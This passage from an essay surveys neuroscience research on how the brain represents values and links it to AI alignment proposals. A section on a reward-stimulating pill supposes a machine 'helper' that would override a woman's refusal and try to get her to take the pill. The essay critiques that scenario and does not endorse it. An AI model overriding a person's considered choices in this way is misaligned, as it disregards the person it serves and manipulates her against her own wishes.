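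Zhou and colleagues also describe a rat version of the juice-choice task, in which rats touched one of two screens to choose between kinds and amounts of food pellet. Silencing the OFC in well-trained rats did not change their preferences or make them less consistent. But feeding rats one kind of pellet beforehand usually changes their preferences, and this change depended on the OFC. The OFC was also necessary in the first session with a new pair of pellets, even if the rats already knew each kind.

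Both accounts fit the pre-feeding result, as they did for the monkeys with OFC damage, because a rat with the region silenced may be unable to link the symbol on the screen to the pellet it is tired of. Lack of practice may explain why silencing the region disturbed choice in mice. Zhou and colleagues ran many of the rat experiments, so confirmation from other laboratories would help.

One way to reconcile the results is to suppose that the OFC's value signals serve learning. *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice* (2022) used a multi-step task in rats to separate learning from choice. Based on recordings and on altering the cells' activity with light, the paper concludes that the signals do not directly drive choice, but inform a learning process elsewhere in the brain that adjusts later choices.

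Other evidence counts against the map account. Barack (2025), in *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*, describes monkeys that had to pick images from one group four times in a row and then one from another group, with nothing on the screen to mark the groups or the stage they had reached. Monkeys with extensive OFC damage did as well as healthy ones, although the task required them to keep track of hidden situations. The hippocampus and the anterior cingulate cortex also represent such situations, so the map is not unique to the OFC, and neither is value.

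Barack, a philosopher, observes that each camp sets aside the damage studies that count against it. Padoa-Schioppa distinguishes the value an animal uses in choosing from the value it uses in learning, and so treats failures to find a learning deficit as irrelevant. Defenders of the map theory have proposed that the OFC only sets or updates the values attached to situations that other regions represent. Barack argues that researchers first assume what the region computes, then use that assumption to decide which findings matter. He does not consider this a fault, but it means that neuroscientists' label for the region partly determines which experiments they count as tests of that label.

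The rival labels lead to different conclusions about the woman's values. If activity in her OFC falls when she sees cake, she may want cake less, or she may expect eating it to have a different result. On the evidence so far, the region probably carries both kinds of information. In one odour task, Zhou and colleagues could separate signals for a rat's position in the sequence from signals for the current value, although the same population of cells carried both.

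### Preferences written as predictions

Some theorists question whether the brain separates beliefs from desires. On their view, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and tries to reduce the error, either by revising the prediction, which is perception, or by acting to make the prediction come true. Active inference, a theory developed chiefly by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, applies this idea to choice. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) explains that the theory represents both beliefs and preferences as probability distributions. The agent assumes that it has achieved its goals and infers which actions most probably led there.

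In its planning form, the agent picks the plan with the lowest expected free energy, G:

G(plan) = Σ Q(o | plan) × ln [Q(o | plan) / P(o)] + ambiguity

The sum runs over possible outcomes o. Q is the probability the agent assigns to each outcome if it follows the plan. P is the probability it assigns to the outcome before considering any plan, and this prior expectation serves as its preference. The sum is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they diverge. Ambiguity penalizes plans that lead to situations where the agent would learn little from its observations.

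Suppose the woman will certainly stay dry with an umbrella and has a 25 per cent chance of getting wet without one. She can always tell whether she is wet, so ambiguity is zero. If her prior expectation of staying dry is 0.99, G is 0.01 with the umbrella and 0.60 without, so she takes it. If the prior is 0.9, G is 0.105 with the umbrella and 0.092 without, so she leaves it at home. As G measures it, a 25 per cent chance of getting wet is closer to her expected 10 per cent than no chance is. P therefore differs from an ordinary utility function, under which a person who prefers being dry would always take a free and weightless umbrella.

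Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, object to the stronger claim that desires are just predictions. On that view, a hungry rat that presses a lever for food is fulfilling two predictions, that its hunger will end and that it will press. Proponents have called the result a "desert landscape", in which goals and drives no longer appear separately. Yon and colleagues accept that the theory could unify the study of minds with the rest of biology, but argue that it does so by losing a distinction we need to explain behaviour. Beliefs should change to fit the world, whereas desires lead us to change the world to fit them.

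Yon and colleagues' argument depends on precision, the weight the brain gives to a prediction or to the evidence against it. Suppose a man's hand is by his side, and his brain predicts that it is at a mug 30 centimetres away. If the prediction has a weight of 0.9 and his senses 0.1, his brain estimates that the hand is 27 centimetres along, and his reflexes move it to match. If the weights are reversed, the estimate is almost correct, at 3 centimetres, but the prediction is too weak to move the hand. Because more weight for one means less for the other, a single state cannot represent both where his hand is and where he wants it to be. Yet people watch their movements as they make them, and correct a reach when something unexpectedly disturbs it. Yon and colleagues add that people with obsessive-compulsive disorder feel strong urges to do things that they believe will have no effect, which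 is hard to explain if the urge and the belief are one prediction.

*Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing* (Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld, 2024) replies to the related objection that predictions cannot motivate anyone by giving a special role to "first priors", predictions that take priority over others in the brain's hierarchy. This may explain why some predictions move us, but it does not by itself show how one state could represent both the hand's position and its goal. Yon and colleagues suggest a better remedy, a version of the theory with separate predictions about the state of the world and about the actions the agent might take. They would welcome this version, but point out that it brings back the distinction between beliefs and desires that the desert landscape was supposed to remove.

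*Active Inference* (2026) defends the theory by arguing that it has always kept beliefs and desires distinct, because the model encodes preferences explicitly and separately from beliefs. This is true of the equation above, where P and Q are different distributions. The paper also attributes all irrationality to the agent's beliefs, preferences or model of the world, and none to its decision mechanism, which always minimises expected free energy. On this view, the cake-eater either expects to eat cake, in the sense that counts as wanting it, or misjudges what cake will do to her. Assuming that her planning is never at fault makes her easier to interpret, but no recording of her brain has established this.

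Whether the brain has a reward module to find depends on the version of the theory. If the brain works as the equation describes, it should store expected outcomes separately from its forecasts, even though both are probabilities. A neuroscientist could then look for a signal that stays the same when the forecast changes. If the desert landscape is right, desires have no separate place in the brain. Any level of the brain's hierarchy could hold one, and its mark would be a prediction that the brain acts on, instead of revising, when evidence contradicts it. This mark is unreliable, like Armstrong's rule that preferences change more slowly than beliefs. A woman who is sure that her missing cat will come home, whatever the neighbours tell her, may go out every night to call it. Her prediction resists evidence and moves her to act, but it may be a stubborn belief, a wish, or both.

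## Separating planning from reward circuitry

According to one hypothesis, the reward function is in the dopamine system and striatum, and the planner is in the frontal lobes. If so, a neuroscientist could use anatomy to label which parts of the brain belong to each. Whether this works depends on what each circuit computes and how the circuits influence one another.

### Learning from prediction errors

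An action often pays off long after the animal takes it, so a learner needs to predict reward. Temporal difference learning, an algorithm that Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced in the 1980s, does this by comparing each prediction with the next one. The learner stores a value V(s) for each state s, which estimates the total reward that will follow from it. When it moves from s to the next state, s′, it computes a reward prediction error, δ:

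δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward received on the way, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The learner then adds a fraction of δ to V(s), so a state that turned out better than predicted gains value.

Suppose a light comes on at unpredictable moments, a tone follows the light, and juice worth 1 follows the tone. A monkey starts with no expectations and adds half of each prediction error to the stored value. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

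| Trial | Error at the light | Error at the tone | Error at the juice | V(light) afterwards | V(tone) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| After many | 0.81 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |

On trial 2, the tone brings no juice but leads to a state the monkey now values at 0.5, so the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45. The light's value rises by half of that. The monkey now half expects the juice, so the error when it arrives falls to 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. After many trials, only the light surprises the monkey. If the juice then fails to arrive, the error is 0 − 1 = −1.

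### The dopamine recordings

In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported the same pattern in the midbrain of macaques. According to *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond*, dopamine neurons fired faster when the monkeys received juice they did not expect. Once a visual cue had come to predict the juice, the neurons responded to the cue instead. When the expected juice did not come, they fired more slowly. In *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, Dudhabhate and Costa (2026) write that 55 to 80 per cent of the recorded neurons behaved this way.

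Later experiments tested whether the signal causes learning. A rat that has learned that a tone predicts food learns little about a second cue presented with the tone, because the food no longer surprises it. In a study that Dudhabhate and Costa describe, Steinberg and colleagues excited the dopamine neurons of rats in this situation, and the rats did learn about the added cue. Other experimenters inhibited the neurons and produced the effects of a negative error.

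The errors also track the reward's value to the animal at that moment. In *Dopamine neurons encode trial-by-trial subjective reward value in an auction-like task*, Hill, Hickman and colleagues (2024) trained monkeys over several years to bid for juice in an auction like the one researchers use with snacks. A monkey's bids for identical amounts of juice varied from trial to trial, and its dopamine responses varied with them.

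The formula does not fit everything that dopamine neurons do. Dudhabhate and Costa report that neurons with different targets behave differently, and that the predicted pattern is clearest in those that project to the ventral striatum. Even there, dopamine release climbs steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, which the simple formula does not predict. A modified version can, if value rises more and more steeply near the goal. The size of a response is also hard to interpret. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* (Schultz, 2010) reports that the neurons scale their responses to the standard deviation of the rewards, so the same extra drop of juice should produce a larger burst when rewards usually vary little.

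### Working backwards to the reward

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* suggests using these errors to recover the reward function, by rearranging the formula:

r = δ − γV(s′) + V(s)

In the example, an observer who knew the errors and the learning rule could reconstruct the values by adding up the updates. After trial 1 the tone has a value of 0.5. The error at the juice on trial 2 is 0.5, so the juice must be worth 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

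This works only if the observer is right about the monkey's starting expectations. Another monkey might enjoy the tone itself, at 0.45, and after a tone value juice at 0.5 and the absence of juice at −0.5. Suppose it also starts out expecting −0.5 whenever the tone sounds. On trial 1 its error at the tone is 0.45 + 0.9 × (−0.5) = 0, and its error at the juice is 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1. On trial 2 the errors are 0.45 and 0.5. Its errors match those in the table on every trial, so the two monkeys would learn the same things and have the same dopamine responses.

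Both monkeys assign the same total worth to a tone followed by juice. They differ over which part of the sequence is good in itself, rather than good only for what it leads to, as Miriam's vaccination was good only because it prevented the flu. An observer can reasonably assume that an untrained animal expects nothing from a tone, but the recordings alone don't establish this. The ambiguity of compatible pairs therefore also arises within the reward system, though in a milder form, because the animal's overall ranking of outcomes stays the same.

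### Three controllers

Neuroscientists commonly distinguish three systems that can control what an animal does.

- The Pavlovian controller produces built-in reactions, such as approaching food and withdrawing from threats.
- The model-free controller stores how well each action has paid off and repeats the best one. Temporal difference learning is one way to build up these stored values.
- The model-based controller learns what each action leads to, and works out the worth of an action from the worth of its likely results.

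The three controllers often favour the same action in familiar surroundings, but they can disagree when a reward's value changes. Suppose a rat learns to press a lever for cheese worth 1, then learns, away from the lever, that the cheese now makes it ill and is worth −5. The model-based controller predicts cheese, looks up its new value and rejects the lever. The model-free controller has stored only that pressing is worth 1, with no record that the reward was cheese, so it still favours pressing. If the rat presses and eats, the prediction error is −5 − 1 = −6. With an update of one tenth of the error, the stored value falls only to 0.4, so the model-free controller favours pressing again. The Pavlovian controller may meanwhile draw the rat towards the smell of food. In an experiment Wayne Hershberger published in 1986, food receded when an animal walked towards it and came closer when the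 animal backed away, but the animals kept walking towards it.

Planning makes better use of knowledge but takes more computation. A planner that looks ten steps ahead with three options at each step has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, sequences to consider, whereas a model-free controller compares three stored numbers. But the planner adjusts immediately when the animal's needs change. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* notes that the worth of an outcome depends on motivation, so water is worth more to a thirsty animal.

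### The two-step task

The controllers are harder to tell apart in people, who rarely repeat an action as mechanically as the rat. In *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) designed a task in which planning and stored values lead to different choices. Seventeen participants each played 201 rounds in a brain scanner. In every round, participants chose between two Tibetan characters and then saw one of two coloured screens. Each character led to its own screen 70 per cent of the time. They then chose between two more options, each with some chance of winning money, and these chances drifted during the experiment.

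Suppose character A usually leads to the pink screen and B to the blue one, and a participant thinks that each screen offers a 0.5 chance of winning. She picks A, lands on blue by the rarer route, and wins. A model-free controller credits A and makes her more likely to choose it again. A planner instead concludes that blue is better than she thought, say 0.7, and recalculates:

A: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.56
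B: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.64

If choosing A leads to a win by the rare route, a planner switches to B, because B more often leads to the same place. Daw and colleagues found evidence of both planning and model-free learning, which repeats rewarded choices. Participants tended to repeat choices that had led to a win, but this tendency depended on whether the win had come by the common or the rare route. The best-fitting model combined the two, with a median weight of 61 per cent on model-free values and 39 per cent on model-based ones.

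Unexpectedly, the scans showed activity in the ventral striatum that matched a mixture of model-free and model-based predictions. On the standard account, errors there come from the model-free system and should ignore the structure of the task. Participants who planned more in their choices also had more model-based signals in this region. Daw and colleagues suggest that the planning system may help to train habits. If so, a rat that learned about the poison could weaken its stored liking for the lever without eating any more cheese. Daw and colleagues also caution that the scanner signal in the striatum combines several sources, so they cannot attribute it to dopamine alone.

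Later work disputes that people mix the two strategies in this task. In *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, Feher da Silva and Hare (2020) gave participants fuller instructions and found that their choices then showed little, if any, model-free influence. They argue that a participant who plans with a wrong idea of the task can look like someone who mixes the two strategies. For example, a participant might wrongly suspect that the way one round unfolds changes the odds in the next. *Rethinking model-based and model-free influences on mental effort and striatal prediction errors* (2023) attributes the mixed signals in the striatum to flaws in earlier analyses, and reports no evidence of model-free prediction errors there after correcting those flaws. If this is right, the striatum, which is the region researchers most often connect with habit learning, may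 reflect model-based predictions in this task.

Recordings from single cells suggest that planning and reward signals are partly separated in the brain. *Neural signatures of model-based and model-free reinforcement learning* reports recordings from 661 neurons in two macaques performing a version of the task. Cells in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, and in the caudate, part of the striatum, followed model-based values. In the caudate, these values reversed when a rare transition sent the monkey to the other state. Cells in the caudate and the neighbouring putamen also responded positively to the present reward and negatively to the previous one, as a model-free prediction error would. The anterior cingulate carried the strongest reward signal of the four regions studied. Reward and planning signals therefore overlap in both the frontal lobes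 and the striatum, so labelling them by anatomy alone would misclassify much of each.

*A habit and working memory model as an alternative account* (Collins, 2025) questions whether the slow, habitual system stores values at all. Collins reanalysed seven datasets with 594 participants, most of whom had to learn by trial and error which of three actions went with each picture. People avoided repeating their mistakes when they had two pictures to learn, but in most of the datasets they stopped doing so when they had six, too many to hold easily in mind. The best explanation combined working memory, which used the feedback, with a habit process that strengthened whatever response the person had made, right or wrong. The habit process can still come to favour good actions, because working memory steers the person towards them often enough for the habit to form.

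These tasks involve points and button presses, and habits formed over years may work differently. But if Collins is right about habits in general, what looks like a stored value may record only how often a person has done something. The cake-eater's evening habit would then reflect many past evenings of eating cake, without any separate judgement that cake is good.

### Three candidates for a person's values

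The evidence so far offers three quantities that someone might identify with a person's values: the reward signal r, which some innate circuit supplies; the learned predictions V; and the worth that the planner assigns to the outcomes it considers. In the cake-eater, r might respond to sugar, V might be high for the bakery and the sofa, and the planner might consider being able to walk easily at seventy.

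#### The planner's outcomes

In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, tentatively favoured the model-based system. People's choices are often inconsistent, but he suggested that this system might contain a more coherent set of preferences, which people might accept as their own on reflection. They might reject the other two systems as crude substitutes that evolved because planning takes a lot of computation. The poisoned cheese example supports his view, since few people would say that the rat's stored value shows what it really wants from the lever.

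Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whom Muehlhauser had consulted, thought this answer looked suspiciously convenient. He worried that people would throw out the other systems and then discover that love and friendship had been in them. A father who jumps up when his baby cries has not compared outcomes, and much of his attachment may consist of such reactions and of warmth built up over many nights. Evolution also acted on the combined behaviour of all three systems. If instinct reliably makes parents comfort a child, there was less selection pressure for the planner to give comfort its full weight, and a machine that relied only on the planner would undervalue comfort.

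Locating values in the planner also leaves open which of its numbers represent ends and which are forecasts. The rat's planner rejected the cheese because it assigned illness a value of −5. That value presumably came from an innate response to being ill or from experience shaped by one. A planning circuit in the brain therefore does more than the planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's model, which receives its reward function from outside.

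#### The reward system

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* summarises a proposal by Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher. He divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the neocortex and parts of the striatum, and a steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. He estimates that 96 per cent of the brain learns its contents from scratch during a person's life. Genes largely fix the steering subsystem, which sends rewards and other training signals to the rest of the brain. Byrnes thinks all human motives ultimately come from these innate circuits, so researchers should study them and the brain's learning rules before trying to decipher an adult cortex. He hopes to find the circuits behind social and moral feelings and build similar drives, with some edits, into machines.

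This would make the search much more manageable, because a small set of innate circuits should be easier to describe than everything a person has learned. But describing the circuits that give rise to a person's values would not necessarily tell us what those values are. Two sisters with nearly the same innate drives may grow up to care about different things, one about chess and the other about horses.

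Songbirds show how learning can change what counts as a reward. A young bird memorises its tutor's song and then practises. Its dopamine neurons fire in bursts when its own song comes out better than expected, and fire less when it comes out worse. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* reports that areas of the cortex involved in remembering the tutor's song compute this evaluation, and raises the possibility that people acquire cultural and aesthetic standards in a similar way. The bird's disposition to copy is innate, but it learns the standard from its tutor, so a record of its innate rewards alone would not include that standard.

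The philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder can accommodate such cases. On their theory, wanting something for its own sake consists in the brain's reward system treating it as a reward, so that representing it as present or absent helps drive reward learning. If a woman wants her daughter to be happy, her brain treats her daughter's happiness as a reward. The dopamine signal is part of what makes this a desire, but what she wants is her daughter's happiness. The theory gives neuroscientists something definite to look for, separates desire from habit, and explains how people can want things that give them no pleasure to think about. Critics can reply that it favours desire's role in learning over its other roles. Someone who defined a desire as whatever moves a person to act would look in a different place, and the recordings would not show that either definition was mistaken.

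#### Learned concepts and shards

Sotala defines values as concepts that sum up situations in which we have received rewards, and that we have come to value for their own sake. Money may begin as a means to food, but it has become an intrinsic value, rather than an instrumental one, if a person still treasures it when it can no longer buy anything. Sotala thinks the brain records these values partly as positive or negative feeling attached to the concept. In principle, this lets an observer test whether a value is intrinsic, but the test requires cutting the concept's link with its original reward and seeing what feeling remains.

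Shard theory, developed by the AI safety researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, also holds that reward shapes what people value without being the thing they value. A reward strengthens the mental steps that led up to it, making them more likely in similar situations. Over time a person acquires many such influences on her decisions, called shards, each active in particular circumstances. A child who often has fun with her grandfather comes to make plans that involve seeing him. Past rewards led her to make these plans, but the plans are about her grandfather and need not include reward.

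Arpaly and Schroeder agree with Turner and Pope that people want things in the world and seldom reward as such. They seem to disagree about what happens if the link to the reward system breaks. Suppose an injury stopped the grandfather's company from counting as a reward, but the girl kept planning visits. On Arpaly and Schroeder's reward theory, she would no longer want to see him for his own sake, and her planning would be a habit left over from when she did. On Turner and Pope's shard theory, she would still value him, at least until other learning removed the habit. An experiment could measure how long the visits continued, but whether they showed that she still wanted to see him would depend on what we mean by wanting.

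### Inferring the brain's objective functions

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* treats the problem as finding the brain's objective functions, meaning the quantities that its learning increases or reduces. It considers several methods for identifying them.

One method is to search for the objective that makes an artificial network's activity most like the brain's. Researchers have learned a good deal about vision this way, but the method has trouble distinguishing between objectives, as in the podcast comparison of word prediction with translation. On Brain-Score, a public benchmark of how well networks match neural data, visual scores across nine datasets have hardly changed in six years. The networks may be too similar to one another, the scores too noisy, or the tests too weak to separate one objective from another. According to the review, the method also works least well outside sensory and motor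 areas, where one would expect most of what people care about to be represented.

A more direct method looks for the reward function itself. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* lists several ways in which real rewards differ from drops of juice in a laboratory. The brain generates its rewards internally and has many kinds, including food, sleep, affection and parental care. These rewards change over a lifetime, and many shrink as the need is met. Under a simple rule, for example, the reward for drinking would equal the decrease in the square of the body's water deficit. For someone three glasses short, the first glass lowers the square from 9 to 4, so its reward is 5. The next two glasses have rewards of 3 and 1, and a fourth has a reward of −1 because it overshoots. A measured reward of 5 for a glass of water would therefore be correct only for someone that thirsty.

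The review suggests three ways to measure such a function. Researchers could trace the wiring that feeds the dopamine system in flies and mice, where the tools are best. They could work backwards from prediction errors, as in the example of the tone and the juice. Or they could use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour, and add brain data to reduce its ambiguity. For example, if an animal wanted nothing, it would be hard to explain why its dopamine neurons respond to juice and why those responses teach it. But the review notes that existing versions of inverse reinforcement learning handle only small problems, and that few researchers have tried combining it with brain recordings.

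Later research has raised doubts about the learning rule that any such reconstruction has to assume. In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) question the usual assumption that a few gradually updated numbers both summarise past rewards and drive future choices. They replace parts of the standard model with flexible artificial neural networks to see which parts the data require. Like Collins's results, this matters for working backwards from prediction errors, because if people learn partly through memory of particular events, an observer who adds up errors to reconstruct V would recover the wrong V, and so the wrong r.

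### A pill that stimulates the reward system

Suppose a doctor offers the cake-eater a daily pill that acts directly on her reward circuits. If she took it, she would feel no need for anything else and would stop seeing her friends. She understands this and refuses.

If her values are the innate reward signal r, she has made a mistake by refusing the pill. Suppose an ordinary good day gives her a total reward of 3 and a day on the pill would give her 10. A helper who accepted this account would treat her refusal as a failure of planning and look for a way to get her to take the pill. Butlin objects to the account for this reason. Byrnes's proposal does not commit him to this conclusion, because he uses innate circuits to explain where motives come from. His theory explains how a person with those circuits could come to dread the pill, but it takes a further judgement to conclude that the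 helper should respect her dread.

If we read her values from the learned predictions V, the result depends on when we measure them. Before the first dose she has no stored value for the pill, so nothing in her habits favours it. Afterwards the value could climb very high. If the pill drives the dopamine neurons directly, it might produce a prediction error of 1 however strongly she expects it. If half of each error is added to V, ten doses of the pill would raise V to 5 and twenty to 10, whereas juice worth 1 can never raise it above 1. Dudhabhate and Costa mention a proposal that unbounded errors of this kind explain addiction, though researchers dispute it. On this account, the stored value that would justify taking the pill comes from having taken it.

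She will refuse if her planner values outcomes such as being a good friend for themselves. But if it ranks outcomes by expected reward, it will predict a reward of 10 a day and she will accept. Muehlhauser's proposal therefore protects her only if the planner's goals no longer depend on the reward system that taught them. Nobody has shown this by recording from planning circuits, because experiments usually offer juice or money, and both rules predict the same choices for those.

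Arpaly and Schroeder's theory supports her refusal more directly. The pill would set off the reward signal without bringing about anything she desires. Her friends would be no better off, and she would lose them. She would have a reason to accept only to the extent that she also wants pleasure for its own sake, and her other desires could outweigh that reason. Shard theory reaches a similar result for a different reason. Concern for her friends is one of the influences that now shape her decisions, so she would judge taking the pill by what it would do to them. These influences would also weigh against the pill because it would train her to want nothing else.

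Sotala turns this kind of judgement into a rule for machines. A machine would change a person's brain to increase her reward only if her present values approved of the change. The rule gives the answer most people would want in this case, but to apply it, the machine must already know which of her reactions to the offer express her values. She may feel curiosity, temptation and disgust about the pill within a minute, and a scan could show all three. A machine that classified her disgust as a value and her temptation as a bias would accept her refusal, but with the labels reversed it would give her the pill.

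## Wanting and liking

The cake-eater may feel tempted by the pill even if she would not enjoy taking it. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, psychologists at the University of Michigan, argue that the brain processes that make a reward attractive differ from those that make it pleasant. They call the attraction "wanting", or incentive salience, and the pleasure "liking". A cue with high incentive salience is hard to ignore and draws an animal towards it, as the smell of a bakery might make the cake-eater cross the street.

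The quotation marks distinguish these processes from everyday wanting and liking. As *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* explains, "wanting" need not involve a conscious goal, so a person can "want" something without noticing, or while sincerely hoping to avoid it. *Dissecting components of reward* (Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge, 2009) treats learning as a third component. A neural signal that rises whenever a reward is near could therefore reflect attraction, pleasure or prediction.

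### Facial reactions to taste

Experimenters usually infer what an animal enjoys from how much it eats, which option it chooses or how hard it works. Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, object that all these tests measure what the animal seeks, so they could not reveal a difference between what attracts it and what it enjoys.

Berridge's laboratory uses facial reactions instead. On the day they are born, human infants lick their lips at sugar and gape at bitter tastes. Apes and monkeys do much the same. Rats stick out their tongues and lick their paws after sugar, and gape and shake their heads after bitter quinine. In the laboratory's standard test, an experimenter pumps a millilitre of solution into a rat's mouth over one minute through an implanted tube, films its face from below using a mirror, and counts the reactions in slow motion. The rat does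 not have to approach the food or decide to eat it. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* argues that this makes the test a better guide to pleasure than how fast an animal licks, because voluntary licking also depends on motivation.

Researchers call the rat's reactions "liking" partly because they resemble those of infants, in whose faces adults think they can see pleasure. Reading pleasure from a face is an assumption of the kind Armstrong described, but the label has further support because the reactions change with the rat's condition and experience. A rat short of salt reacts to strong brine much as it reacts to sugar, and a rat that has fallen ill after a sweet drink gapes the next time it tastes that drink. The reactions therefore depend on how good a taste is for that rat at that moment, as we would expect of pleasure.

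### Rats without dopamine

In the 1980s many neuroscientists believed that dopamine produced pleasure, a view Roy Wise had put forward. Berridge recalls in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* that he and his colleagues believed it too and assumed that "wanting" and "liking" always went together. On that view, a rat without dopamine should stop enjoying sugar.

To test this, Berridge and Robinson injected 28 rats with a toxin that destroys dopamine neurons, and gave another ten the same injection without the toxin. Most of the poisoned rats stopped eating, even with soft cereal in the cage, so the experimenters tube-fed them to keep them alive. Twelve refused all food throughout the tests. On average, these twelve had lost 90 per cent of the dopamine in the neostriatum, the upper part of the striatum, and 74 per cent in the nucleus accumbens, which lies below it. Three had lost more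 than 99 per cent in both.

The experimenters put sugar solution directly into the rats' mouths. The twelve rats showed as many signs of pleasure as the healthy ones, and more when the solution was stronger. Eight rats that had lost over 98 per cent of their neostriatal dopamine averaged 5.9 positive reactions, compared with 3.3 in the healthy group, but the three most depleted rats did not exceed the healthy group. All the groups showed similar disgust at quinine.

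These faces might have been reflexes. Rats whose forebrain no longer communicates with the brainstem still lick and gape, but they cannot learn to dislike a taste. Berridge and Robinson therefore gave eight of the depleted rats and seven healthy ones an unfamiliar sweet drink, each time followed by an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. After three rounds, both groups reacted to the drink mainly with disgust, so the forebrain of the depleted rats was evidently still shaping their reactions. However, one of the three most depleted rats showed as many positive reactions as before, along with the new disgust, and three animals are a small sample for a conclusion about near-total loss.

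The experiment also bears on the prediction-error account, in which dopamine drives learning, because these rats learned a new dislike with almost no dopamine. Berridge and Robinson leave open whether such rats could also learn a new pleasure.

### Mice with too much dopamine

If dopamine produces "wanting", extra dopamine should make animals pursue rewards more keenly without enjoying them more. *Hyperdopaminergic mutant mice have higher "wanting" but not "liking" for sweet rewards* (2003) tested this with mice that had 10 per cent of the normal amount of the dopamine transporter, a protein that clears dopamine from the gaps between neurons. As a result, they had 70 per cent more dopamine there than normal mice.

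The study began with twelve mutant and twelve normal mice, but three mutants died within days when the experimenters withheld food for 22 hours at a time. The experimenters cut the period to 8 hours, and the remaining mice learned to run along an alley for a piece of sweet breakfast cereal. During training, the mutants paused an average of 1.3 times per trial, compared with 15.2 for the normal mice, and turned back less often. They were no faster while running, which suggests that they were more intent on the cereal and not simply stronger. The normal mice caught up after a few more sessions. In their home cages, the mutants ate about a fifth more food. But when the mice drank sugar solutions of three strengths, the mutants' faces showed no more pleasure than the normal mice's.

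Electrical stimulation of a rat's lateral hypothalamus, which activates dopamine pathways among others, can make the rat eat avidly. Berridge and Elliot Valenstein found that this stimulation did not increase rats' signs of pleasure at a taste, and if anything made them show more disgust. An observer who watched only the eating would wrongly conclude that the stimulation had made the food taste better.

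### Small sites that increase pleasure

Some drugs do increase "liking". Morphine in the shell (the outer part) of the nucleus accumbens makes rats react more positively to sweet tastes and eat more. Damage to the nearby ventral pallidum can make a rat gape at sugar. *'Liking' and 'wanting' food rewards* (Berridge, 2009) describes "hedonic hotspots" of about a cubic millimetre in both structures. By contrast, *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction* (Berridge and Robinson) describes the systems for "wanting" as large and robust.

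The nucleus accumbens contributes to both wanting and liking, so greater activity there in a human scan does not show which of them has increased. A typical fMRI measurement averages over a cube of tissue 2 or 3 millimetres on each side, or 8 to 27 cubic millimetres. Human hotspots may be larger than a rat's, but a scanner could still blend their signal with that of the surrounding tissue.

In daily life, wanting and liking mostly rise and fall together. Hunger and morphine, for example, both make food more attractive and more pleasant. Separating the two in these animals took brain damage, mutation or an electrode, which is one reason why anyone who relies on choices alone can overlook the difference for a long time.

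### A cue for a disgusting taste

Mike Robinson, a different Robinson, and Berridge separated "wanting" from past experience in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (2013). They trained 12 rats with three metal levers that slid out of the walls. After one lever appeared, a pump squirted brine about three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth. After another, the rat got sugar solution. Nothing followed the third lever. The rats learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever and to turn away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

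After at least 50 pairings, the experimenters injected the rats with two drugs that imitate the bodily signals of salt deficiency, which the rats had never experienced. The next day, the experimenters presented the levers without any liquid. Although the rats had only ever found the brine disgusting, they went to the salt lever the first time it appeared, sniffed and gnawed it, and pressed it down over 1,000 per cent more than on any earlier day. They still approached the sugar lever and ignored the lever that predicted nothing.

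Later that day the rats tasted the brine again and reacted positively to it 40 times as often as before. After several days with normal salt levels, the lever repelled them again, though less strongly than at first, even though they had not tasted brine that strong in the meantime.

In separate rats, the experimenters measured Fos, a protein that neurons produce after strong activity. The salt lever and the deficiency together raised Fos by up to 1,700 per cent in part of the nucleus accumbens. The deficiency alone raised it less and in fewer places, so the full response depended on both the cue and the deficiency.

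### The model of incentive salience

Temporal difference learning cannot easily explain the first approach to the lever. In that model, the settled value of a state is

V(s) = r + γV(s′)

where r here stands for the reward that the animal has learned to expect. The value changes only when a new experience produces a prediction error. Jun Zhang, Berridge and colleagues proposed in 2009 that the brain adjusts this learned value at the moment the animal meets a cue. In the form that Robinson and Berridge apply to the salt lever, its incentive salience is

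Ṽ(s) = (r + log κ) + γV(s′)

where κ represents the current state of the body and of the brain's dopamine and related circuits. If the animal is in the same state as during training, κ is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the cue keeps its learned value.

Suppose training gave the salt lever an r of −2 and nothing of value follows it. In a normal state its incentive salience is −2, and the rat avoids it. If salt deficiency raises κ to 50, incentive salience becomes −2 + 3.9 = 1.9, and the rat approaches. On the learning account, the lever's value stays at −2 until the rat tastes the brine again. If the brine is now worth 2 and the rat adds half of each prediction error to the lever's value, that value rises to 0 after one taste and to 1 after two. The two accounts therefore predict different behavior on the first trial, before the rat has tasted the brine again, and the rats behaved as the incentive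 salience model predicts.

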